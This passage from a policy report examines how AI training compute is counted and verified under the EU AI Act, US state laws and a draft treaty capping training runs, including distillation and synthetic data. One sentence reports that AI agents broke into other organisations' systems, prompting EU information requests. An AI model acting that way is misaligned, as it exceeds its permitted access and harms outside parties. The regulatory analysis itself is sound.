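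The exchanges probably took little compute compared with training Claude. Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size or the number of tokens involved, so the following figures are only an illustration. Suppose the model had 200 billion active parameters and had trained on 30 trillion tokens, and that each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges involved 10,000 tokens, counting both prompts and answers:

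2 × (200 × 10⁹) × (130 × 10⁹) = 5.2 × 10²² FLOP (exchanges)

6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (training the teacher)

Training takes about 700 times as much compute as the exchanges. The assumed model size does not affect this ratio, because it appears in both calculations. If long coding sessions raised the average to 100,000 tokens per exchange, training would still take about 70 times as much compute.

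The smaller number measures the computation that MiniMax caused. The larger number measures compute that Anthropic would have used anyway, and whether any of it counts toward MiniMax's total depends on the same accounting choice as for Behemoth and its students. MiniMax could not report either number accurately, because only Anthropic knows Claude's size and training compute.

It is also difficult to detect such a teacher from the student model. When DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, the grades could influence training without any of Claude's text entering the dataset. More obvious signs can be misleading. Denain and Wu mention that GLM-5, a model from Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude, but they give this little weight because GLM-5 could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

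## The EU AI Act: which hidden compute the law counts

The EU AI Act makes accounting choices like these legal questions, because it places extra duties on the developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. In July 2025, the European Commission, which enforces this part of the act, explained what counts toward that number. Developers have to include the compute used to generate text for their own use, even if they throw most of the text away. They may leave out experiments, failed runs and the training of teacher models.

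### A presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

Article 51 of the act concerns general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class meant for models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Capabilities are hard to establish before release, so the article presumes a model is this capable if the "cumulative amount of computation used for training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

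The threshold does not prohibit any model. A provider can contest the classification of a model above it, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

Recital 111, in the act's preamble, extends "cumulative" compute to "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Read literally, this covers most hidden compute, including ablations, which developers run to make their models more capable.

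The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is narrower. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to updating its parameters. A list of exclusions removes much of what this rule seems to include. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

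The guidelines also use a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates counts toward this threshold, so a single model can have two different legal figures for its training compute.

### The annex item by item

| Compute | Counts towards 10²⁵? | Reason in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes | It contributes directly to the model |
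| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | The discarded samples were necessary to obtain the selected ones |
| Training weights that the developer merged or started from | Yes | None beyond the general rule |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (searching for harmful behaviour) | No | They are purely diagnostic |
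| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | They help only through lessons learnt by humans |
| Training parent models, the annex's term for teachers | No | None |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | None |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | None |

**Discarded samples.** In the annex's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The law therefore covers the rejection factor k, which neither the weights nor a training transcript can reveal. But developers may leave out failed data-generation experiments whose results they discard. A company that generates a trillion tokens and keeps 1% of them must count the compute for the whole trillion, but it need not count any of that compute if it then rejects the last 1% as well.

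The distinction works for clear cases, such as a filter that rejects bad answers or a prompt that never produced anything useful, but it is harder to apply to real projects. The text that Pleias left out of SYNTH probably came partly from selection and partly from trial and error. If the dataset were private, Pleias would have to divide the GPU-hours behind that text into two groups that the law treats differently.

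The same problem arises when a developer selects among training runs. Ai2 tried four fine-tuning runs for Olmo 3's larger model and averaged two of them. Those two count under the rule on merged weights. The other two helped Ai2 choose which runs to average, much as the 90 rejected samples help with selection in the annex's example, but they look more like experiments, which do not count.

When a developer merges models or starts from existing weights, the training compute of those weights also counts. This is the only hidden item that weights-only analysis can help with, because a lineage test can identify a published ancestor. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

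**Public synthetic data.** The stated reason for this exclusion makes sense for a developer that downloads a dataset and cannot tell which parts a machine wrote. But the exclusion also covers the company that generated the dataset, and the reason doesn't apply there because the company knows where the data came from. Ai2 released Olmo 3's training data, so it could leave out the 4.87 million chip-hours it used to generate data. A developer near the threshold could lower its count by publishing a dataset, without changing the model. That would help other researchers, but it would make the count a worse measure of the model's capabilities.

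**Evaluations.** A safety test on a finished model is purely diagnostic, so it does not count. An evaluation that helps engineers choose between data mixtures is not purely diagnostic, because the choice improves the model. It probably does not count either, because its result is a lesson learnt by humans.

The exclusion for experiments removes the most compute, covering 82% of the H100 hours for Olmo 3. It is also easier to defend than it looks, because the threshold is meant to stand in for capability. A laboratory that wastes ten times as much compute on bad ideas does not get a better model, so counting that compute would make the total less informative about capability.

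The phrase "by humans" is the exclusion's weak point. A program can test hundreds of data mixtures and use the best one in training without anyone looking at the results, and AI systems already drive some of the research at Anthropic. On a literal reading, the exclusion does not apply to those experiments, so they would count under the general rule. Two companies could then report different totals for identical experiments because a person read the results at one and a program read them at the other. The annex does not address this case, which will become more common.

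The annex excludes the compute used to train a teacher model and gives no reason for doing so. This exclusion is the hardest to reconcile with the threshold's purpose, because developers use distillation to pass capabilities from one model to another. It also fits badly with the rule on reused weights. A large model's training compute counts in full if a developer cuts the model down to a smaller one and continues training, but not at all if the smaller model is instead trained to imitate the large one.

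Two practical arguments support the exclusion. A developer that uses another company's model as a teacher usually cannot find out how much compute went into it, and the provider of a teacher on the EU market has its own obligations. Neither argument applies to a teacher that a company trains itself and never releases, such as Meta's Behemoth.

The exclusion covers only the teacher's training. Running a teacher to write private training text counts, and the general rule suggests that running it to produce target probabilities does too. How those runs are counted could decide whether Llama 4 Maverick exceeds the threshold. Its total is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold, if Behemoth's forward passes for all of Maverick's tokens are included, but below 8.6 × 10²⁴ if the passes Behemoth needed for its own training anyway are left out. The annex does not explain how to treat a computation that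 serves two models at once.

The annex also leaves out the compute for training reward models, again without giving a reason. It does not mention the compute for scoring rollouts with them. The rollouts are private synthetic data, so the compute for generating them should count, even if the developer discards them.

### A different line from outside experts

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, commissioned a study of the same question from four outside experts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, start from the principle that compute counts if it directly contributes to parameter updates in the released model. For unclear cases they ask whether a computation does either of two things:

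- It updates the final model's parameters.
- It creates inputs that depend on the current state of the model being trained.

If it does neither, it stays out. The test separates work that belongs to one model from work that another developer could reuse.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows how the test works. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on that move took only 10¹¹, so more than 99% of the compute went into generating data. Erben and colleagues would count all of it, because the games reflected what the network could do at that moment and would be much less useful for training a different one.

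By contrast, they conclude that the compute used to produce most preference-tuning data doesn't count. In their example, Ai2's Tülu 3, several models answer a set of prompts, another model grades the answers, and the developer selects pairs of better and worse answers. The compute for these steps is excluded because other developers could train on the same prompts, answers and grades. The compute used during training to calculate the probabilities that the model assigns to those answers does count, because those probabilities are specific to that model.

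The study and the guidelines therefore differ on ordinary synthetic text. The compute used to generate a private dataset of machine-written textbooks counts under the guidelines. It does not count under the study's test, because someone else could train on the dataset. The study's test has the advantage that publishing a dataset would not change whether its compute counts, and developers would not have to divide that compute among several models. Its legal weakness is that recital 111 names synthetic data generation as an example of what to include.

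Erben and colleagues would also let providers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. They recommend raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because the lower figure would cover too many older models. They think a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The study appeared in October 2025, after the guidelines. Its authors had belonged to an expert group that advised on the guidelines, but the study does not represent the Commission's position.

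### One developer, three totals

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. An unreleased teacher model with 250 billion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, plus another nine trillion that the company discarded. The teacher had been trained on 20 trillion tokens. The company also ran experiments that used twice as much compute as the final training run.

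| Item | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Weights-only | Legal | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Generating the text it kept | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generating the text it discarded | 4.5 | – | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Training the teacher | 30 | – | – | 30 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 12 | – | – | 12 |
| Evaluations and training reward models | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6** | **11** | **54** |

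Even an inspector who knew the exact number of training tokens would estimate the model's compute at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and conclude that it was well below the threshold. Counting the compute spent on the discarded text brings its legal total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the presumption applies.

The legal total is still only a fifth of the full total. The law counts about a tenth of the 48 × 10²⁴ FLOP used outside the final run.

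Small changes in how the company works can have a large effect on the legal total:

| Change | Legal total |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| The company keeps everything the teacher writes, and so generates only one trillion tokens | 6.5 × 10²⁴ |
| It publishes the synthetic dataset | 6 × 10²⁴, if the discarded text is also exempt |
| It starts the model from part of the teacher's weights | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
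| It runs twice as many experiments | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

Under the test Erben and colleagues propose, the original version would also come to 6 × 10²⁴, because other developers could reuse the teacher's text. The model would then fall below the current threshold.

### The 30% margin

Providers may use any method to estimate their compute, as long as their best judgement is that the true figure lies within 30% of the estimate they report. They must also document their assumptions. If a provider reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵. Even with the full 30% error, a model estimated below 7.7 × 10²⁴ is under the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and one estimated above 1.43 × 10²⁵ is over it. Between those values, an honest and careful estimate can still put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

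The annex describes two ways to estimate compute. One counts six operations for each parameter, for each training token. The other multiplies the number of chips by the time in use, the chips' peak rate and their utilisation. Either method can give an estimate outside the permitted margin of error if a provider applies it carelessly.

The annex limits the parameter formula to "some dense" models and defines its first term as the total parameter count. DeepSeek-V3 is not dense. Using its 671 billion total parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while using its 37 billion active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. The annex's worked examples for the hardware formula assume 50% utilisation, but Ai2 achieved about 28% when training the larger Olmo 3 model. If a provider with Ai2's utilisation assumed 50%, its true compute would be about 44% lower than the figure it reported.

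Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models for which Epoch AI had both kinds of estimate. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is more than the margin allows if the lower one is wrong. The researchers suggest that providers report both figures and that the regulator use the geometric mean. Companies with complete records should estimate more accurately than outsiders using public information, so their two figures may differ less.

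All these errors are small compared with the effect of the counting rules. In the invented example, the margin changes the legal total by less than a third in either direction, while including the teacher's training would almost quadruple it.

### What an inspector could check without records

The legal total can never be smaller than the final run's compute. If an inspector can show from a model's parameter count and published token count that the final run alone exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, the presumption applies. A lower result proves very little, because the legal total may also include compute used outside the final run.

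DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training, for example, comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 3% short of the Act's 10²⁵ threshold. If post-training added a tenth or more, as it did to the cost of V3.2, the model would exceed the threshold even without counting private synthetic data. But the 6ND formula is approximate, and an outsider cannot tell whether the model is over the threshold.

Erben and colleagues divide the verification problem into checking the amounts that companies declare and finding training runs that they do not declare. Their options for declared amounts are these:

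- The regulator compares the hardware estimate with the parameter estimate and investigates large differences.
- Cloud companies, which know how many chips a customer used and for how long, confirm the amount.

To find undeclared runs, they suggest the following:

- Cloud companies identify large customers, as banks do under money-laundering rules.
- Regulators keep a database of large computing clusters and their owners.
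- Regulators look for models that perform better than their declared compute would predict.
- Employees can report violations safely.

Comparing the two estimates catches mistakes and careless false reports, but it would not catch a company that halved both the token count and the GPU-hours it reported, as the check on DeepSeek-V3 showed. Hardware records can do more because they cover everything that ran on a cluster, but someone still has to decide which jobs count. A cloud company can see that a customer used 10,000 chips for a month without knowing whether they were generating training data, which counts, or testing a new architecture, which does not.

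Under the EU's rules, looking for models that perform surprisingly well would flag many whose providers had reported correctly. Distillation makes a student model better than its own training compute would suggest, and the provider may lawfully leave out the teacher's training. The method could also miss a wasteful developer that had crossed the threshold and produced a mediocre model. It may be useful for deciding whom to question, but a flag is not evidence of a violation.

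Erben and colleagues doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new laws or international agreements. They also note that the AI Act does not clearly entitle the regulator to cloud companies' data.

### Microsoft's objection to counting synthetic data

Before the Commission adopted the guidelines, Microsoft asked for the removal of the requirement to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Its German subsidiary made the request in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, which it sent to Germany's economy ministry on 23 June 2025, according to the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025). Microsoft argued that a whole synthetic dataset rarely ends up in the final training mixture, so the compute used to generate it has no direct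 connection to the data in the final run. It also said that isolating the compute behind the portions that are used is "technically infeasible".

The final guidelines, published less than four weeks later, kept the requirement. The annex's example also addresses much of the objection. A developer must count the compute for all the samples it generated, so it does not have to isolate the compute behind the ones it used. It needs to know how many tokens the generator processed or how long the chips ran. Ai2 and Pleias, which have far fewer resources than Microsoft, recorded their generation hours separately.

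The required precision is also low, because the 30% margin applies to the total. If a developer estimates that generation added 10% to the compute of its final run, but it actually added 40%, the developer's estimate of the total is still within the margin. In the same document, Microsoft itself called compute "the more practical and readily trackable metric" compared with the amount of training data.

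The objection is stronger for data that a company made years ago, for earlier models, on machines that were also serving customers. The company may not be able to tell from its logs which jobs produced which text. The annex also gives no rule for dividing the compute behind one private dataset among several models. On its plain wording, all of that compute counts toward every model trained on the dataset, even one that used only a small part of it. A company that bought text from another company may not know the size of the model that wrote it. These problems are reasons to add an allocation rule and accept rough estimates. Dropping the requirement would leave out compute that can exceed that of the final training run, as the Phi-4 calculations show.

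Microsoft also asked the EU to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the same number that Erben and colleagues later recommended.

### Revision and enforcement in 2026

The July 2025 guidelines remain the version on the Commission's website. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of that summer's amendments to the act, lists no change to the 10²⁵ threshold. (It dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission's page gives 18 July 2025.) The threshold may still change, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of it among the year's priorities.

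The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It is therefore not limited to what an outside inspector could learn, but its capacity is modest. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

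Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, one of the measures Erben and colleagues had recommended.

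In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen spoke about requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, quotes her as naming security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She did not name training compute. Both companies' leading models are so large that their status under the Act is hardly in doubt, so the counting rules will matter more for developers close to the threshold.

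### California and New York

Two American state laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Its definition doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or experiments, so the natural reading is that their compute doesn't count. The invented company's total would then be 6 × 10²⁴, the same as the weights-only figure.

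The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 treated distillation differently. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million, regardless of how few operations its training took. It did not add the teacher's compute to the student's total, so regulators did not have to decide how to divide that compute among several students. They still had to know that a teacher existed to apply the rule. New York later rewrote much of the act along the lines of California's law.

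## A draft treaty with a cap on training runs: what weights could verify

The EU, California and New York attach duties to a compute threshold, while a draft treaty from November 2025 would ban training above one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty, under which the US and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds such AI with present methods. They acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist yet.

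The cap applies to individual training runs, so a reliable estimate of a final run's compute would be close to the number needed to verify compliance. Most hidden compute falls outside the cap, and the draft addresses it mainly through limits on chips and research.

### What the draft would ban

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Declaration, prior approval and monitoring |
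| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban, which also covers further training of models made before the agreement |

To start a monitored run, a developer would have to give the coalition's technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the run's FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could ask for copies of the model during training or order a pause. The body could also make exceptions, for example for medical technology. People could keep using models of any size from before the agreement.

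Within 120 days, any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. MIRI's *Summary* compares that limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards. Governments would also have to ban or monitor research that could make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train.

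These numbers are low by current standards. The final runs of DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), Llama 4 Maverick (2.2 × 10²⁴) and the larger Olmo 3 model (1.1 × 10²⁴) exceed the cap. Phi-4 and SmolLM3 would have needed approval.

### What counts as a training run

The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" (trials of different training settings). A FLOP in a low-precision number format counts as a full FLOP, so training in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek does, does not reduce the compute counted.

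Post-training is a separate run with its own limit. The draft does not specify whether compute is summed across the runs behind one model. If a developer used 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP for pre-training and 0.9 × 10²³ for post-training, each run would be within its limit, but the total would exceed 10²⁴. The EU avoids this ambiguity by counting cumulative compute.

Ablations are also training runs, but most are far too small to need approval. A typical SmolLM3 ablation took 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A hundred would total 2.7 × 10²² FLOP and would need approval if they counted as one large-scale search. The draft does not define "large-scale" or specify which trials belong to the same search.

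Using a model to write training data changes no parameters, so on a plain reading of the draft it does not count toward the cap. Reinforcement learning does count, but the draft leaves open whether that includes generating the rollouts. The EU's rule is nearly the opposite, since it counts private synthetic data and leaves out experiments.

The draft's articles do not mention distillation. A student's training would count as one run and its teacher's as another, and a teacher trained before the agreement could be any size. DeepSeek-V3 could therefore teach a new model whose own run took 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could still prevent this through the list of approved methods, which covers ways of generating and selecting data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests limiting how much AI-generated data is used in training or which models may produce it.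 Such a rule would avoid the question of how to divide a teacher's compute among its students.

### Why the drafters chose 10²⁴

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that limiting capabilities would in principle be better than limiting FLOP. But developers can estimate FLOP before training, while they can measure capabilities only afterward, when it may be too late.

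Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligent model would take. The drafters compare this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argue that the right decision is to brake. They therefore set the cap slightly below the training compute of models they considered safe, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

They also wanted a margin for better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and they imagined the agreement taking effect in one to two years. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

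The lower threshold fits the limit on chips. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Hobbyists are therefore unlikely to cross even the lower threshold by accident.

The post-training limit is for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights, so governments cannot stop people from using them but could try to stop large modifications. The limit leaves plenty of room for ordinary post-training. Reinforcement learning for the larger Olmo 3 Think model took at least 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, including rollouts, or about a twentieth of the limit.

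### What a bound on the final run proves

Inspectors would have the code and data for declared runs, so weights-only analysis would matter mainly for models that nobody had declared. Rearranging the 6ND formula turns a cap into a number of tokens:

D = cap / (6 · N)

For a model with 8 billion parameters, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to 21 trillion tokens, and the 10²² threshold to 208 billion. The inspector then has to judge whether the developer used more tokens than that.

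For very large models, the parameter count N is strong evidence by itself that training exceeded the cap. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model that uses all its parameters for every token takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP if the model has more than about 91 billion parameters. A developer could stay under the cap by using less text, but the model would then have little training for its size. For small models, whether training exceeded the cap depends on the token count.

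The draft caps single runs, but a treaty could also cap cumulative compute per model or total development compute. Cumulative compute adds whatever else went into the model, such as the training of its ancestors, generated data and perhaps teachers. Total development compute adds experiments and failed runs:

final run ≤ cumulative compute ≤ total development compute

A bound on the final run therefore has different consequences under each cap:

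| Finding about the final run | Cap on the final run | Cap on cumulative compute | Cap on total development compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took at least this much, and that is above the cap | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| It took at most this much, and that is below the cap | Compliance | Undecided | Undecided |
| The cap lies between the two bounds | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

Phi-4's final run took 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, below 10²⁴. If a model with 200 billion active parameters wrote its synthetic data and Microsoft kept all of it, cumulative compute was 1.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just above that threshold. All of Moshi's final training took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation, but the whole project took 4.6 × 10²⁴. Moshi would comply with the first cap but use more than four times the compute the third allows.

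The findings in the table depend on the bounds, and weights alone cannot provide a strict bound. Suppose measurement error could inflate an estimate by a factor of 2, and distillation could inflate it by a further factor of 3.3, as in the Maverick example. The estimate would then have to reach about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP before it clearly showed a breach of a 10²⁴ cap. Upper bounds are even weaker, because a developer can waste any amount of compute on poor data without making the model better.

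A treaty that worked would make these estimates more accurate. Scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and MIRI suggests that if progress on both stopped, it might be possible to predict reliably what a given amount of compute can produce. This would also help an inspector estimate compute from performance, although distillation from an unknown teacher model could still distort the result.

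Because of the exemption for older models, the inspector also has to know when the training took place. A model that knows about events after the agreement took effect must have had some training since then. Lineage tests can then show whether it descends from an older public model, in which case the limit is 10²³ instead of 10²⁴. But they cannot show whether the developer exceeded that limit.

### Multiplying by a typical ratio

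Under a cap on total development compute, an inspector might multiply the final run by a typical total-to-final ratio. For a final run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP and a cap of 10²⁴, the developer is over the cap if the ratio is above 3.3. The project records give ratios on both sides of that number:

| Source of the ratio | Ratio | Estimated total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, pre-training only | 1.6 | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Under the cap |
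| Median of the 2024 estimate for four large models | 2.2 | 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP | Under the cap |
| Olmo 3, with experiments at half the utilisation of final runs | 3.3 | 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Just under the cap |
| Olmo 3, in GPU-hours | 5.6 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Over the cap |
| Moshi | 26 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Over the cap |

Olmo 3 appears twice because the utilisation of its experiments is unknown.

Choosing the most similar project does not help much, since SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 are both conventional text models. With ratios from 1.6 to 26, the method is inconclusive for any final run between about 4 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a range that includes SmolLM3, Granite-4.0 micro and Qwen3-1.7B.

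Estimating the final run's compute from weights adds further error. If the final run took between 1.5 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the total could be anywhere from 2.4 × 10²³ to 1.6 × 10²⁵, a 66-fold range. The ratios also come from developers who had no cap on their experiments, and a developer close to a cap would presumably run fewer. A regulator might use typical ratios to decide whose records to request, but cannot use them to establish a breach.

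### Should a cap cover experiments?

One argument for leaving experiments out, which also supports the EU's exclusion, is that compute is a stand-in for capability and failed runs do not make a model more capable. MIRI and the industry group Frontier Model Forum, in its *Issue Brief*, both treat training compute this way. A cap on all development compute could also discourage safety testing, since every test would use up part of the developer's allowance. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) lists avoiding such disincentives among the aims of its proposed accounting standards.

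This argument does not justify counting only the final run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that distillation, synthetic data and reward models can use significant compute and improve capabilities, yet often go uncounted. Pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but that share has since fallen. A cap meant to track capability should therefore apply to cumulative compute, including some share of the compute used for teacher models.

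The argument for counting experiments is that they reduce the compute later models need. If that requirement falls to a third each year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could reach it without approval. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of average progress. They therefore combine the cap with limits on research.

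The best evidence on whether a compute cap could slow such progress comes from Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett, also at MIRI, listed 36 innovations in pre-training that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including those the two models inherited from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett went back to the original paper, added up the compute for every model trained in it, and recorded the speed of the hardware. Some examples:

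| Innovation | Purpose | Compute for the paper's experiments | Hardware speed (10¹² FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 23 |
| Transformer | Basic design of the model | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps signals in the model at a stable scale | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up attention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2,540 |
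| ZeRO | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

A quarter of the innovations took negligible compute. They were mostly faster ways to do the same calculation, so the researchers could show that they worked without training a full model. Some, such as ZeRO, still needed a lot of hardware.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

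The draft's thresholds are much looser than the caps in that test. Training GPT-2 took around 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the amount that would require approval, and 16 H100s can do that much computation in less than a day. A developer with a total allowance of 10²⁴ FLOP could run a thousand studies of that size. An allowance small enough to prevent them would also rule out training almost any useful language model.

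Barnett's figures include only published experiments, so they omit failed attempts, earlier work and later tests at larger scale. But even if the true compute for a 10²¹ FLOP study was 26 times higher, as in the Moshi project, it would be only about a fortieth of the 10²⁴ FLOP cap. The figures may also overstate the compute the research required, since researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. Barnett's study leaves out post-training and the private methods of companies like OpenAI.

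Caps may have more effect on future research. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that if this continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and caps at that level could then slow progress. Ideas that work in small models also often fail in large ones. Scher cites research showing that the benefit of several important innovations depends on training scale, so a ban on large runs would make such innovations harder to test.

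The evidence supports addressing experiments in the treaty, but not adding them to the same FLOP total as training. One developer can use 10²⁴ FLOP on failed runs and learn little, while another can develop an architecture as important as the transformer with 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Rules based on the purpose of research can distinguish these cases, though they are harder to define and more intrusive to enforce.

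### What chips and records could add

An inspector who wants to clear a developer under all three caps needs an upper bound on total development compute. The capacity of the developer's chips provides one, as it did for DeepSeek-V3. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) applies this idea to cloud companies, whose record of a customer's total compute use is an upper bound on the compute used by any single job.

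The method works well for small users, because sixteen H100s need a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP even at their full 8-bit rate. Kyutai's main cluster of 1,016 H100s could reach that total in less than six days, so for any sizeable laboratory the inspector also needs to know what the chips were used for.

| Evidence | Final run | Generated data and teachers | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights with a reliable token count | Yes | No | No |
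| Transcript of the final run | Yes | No | No |
| Hardware receipts traced back from the weights | Yes | Yes, if they were made on equipped chips | Mostly not |
| Accounts for everything the chips did | Yes | Yes, if they were made on those chips | Yes |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals for international agreements. It credits several central ideas to a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, including tracking chips from the factory, proving what a training run did without exposing its details, and rerunning declared work to check it. Later proposals add cameras, inspectors, and measurements of power use and network traffic. If doubts remain, inspectors can have the chips switched off.

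Koopmanschap and Barten expect such measures to work for chips that inspectors know about, but they think enforcement will first fail at finding unknown chips as the compute needed for a violation falls. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. This gap matters most for experiments, which need far fewer chips than large training runs. Scher also regards secret data centres as the hardest problem in verifying limits on research.

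**Developers' records.** Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify research limits. One would require developers to keep records of code changes, meetings and computing jobs, and to show them to inspectors on request. This would be easier to introduce than stationing auditors inside companies, but would give weaker evidence. Ai2's and Kyutai's accounts show that laboratories can keep such records in enough detail to estimate the hidden share of compute.

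Scher also proposes reviewing the code of monitored training runs for new methods. A developer whose experiment succeeds will want to use the result in a larger run, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that someone had done the research. Weights-only analysis could help a little, because the configuration file shows a new architecture but not a new way of selecting data.

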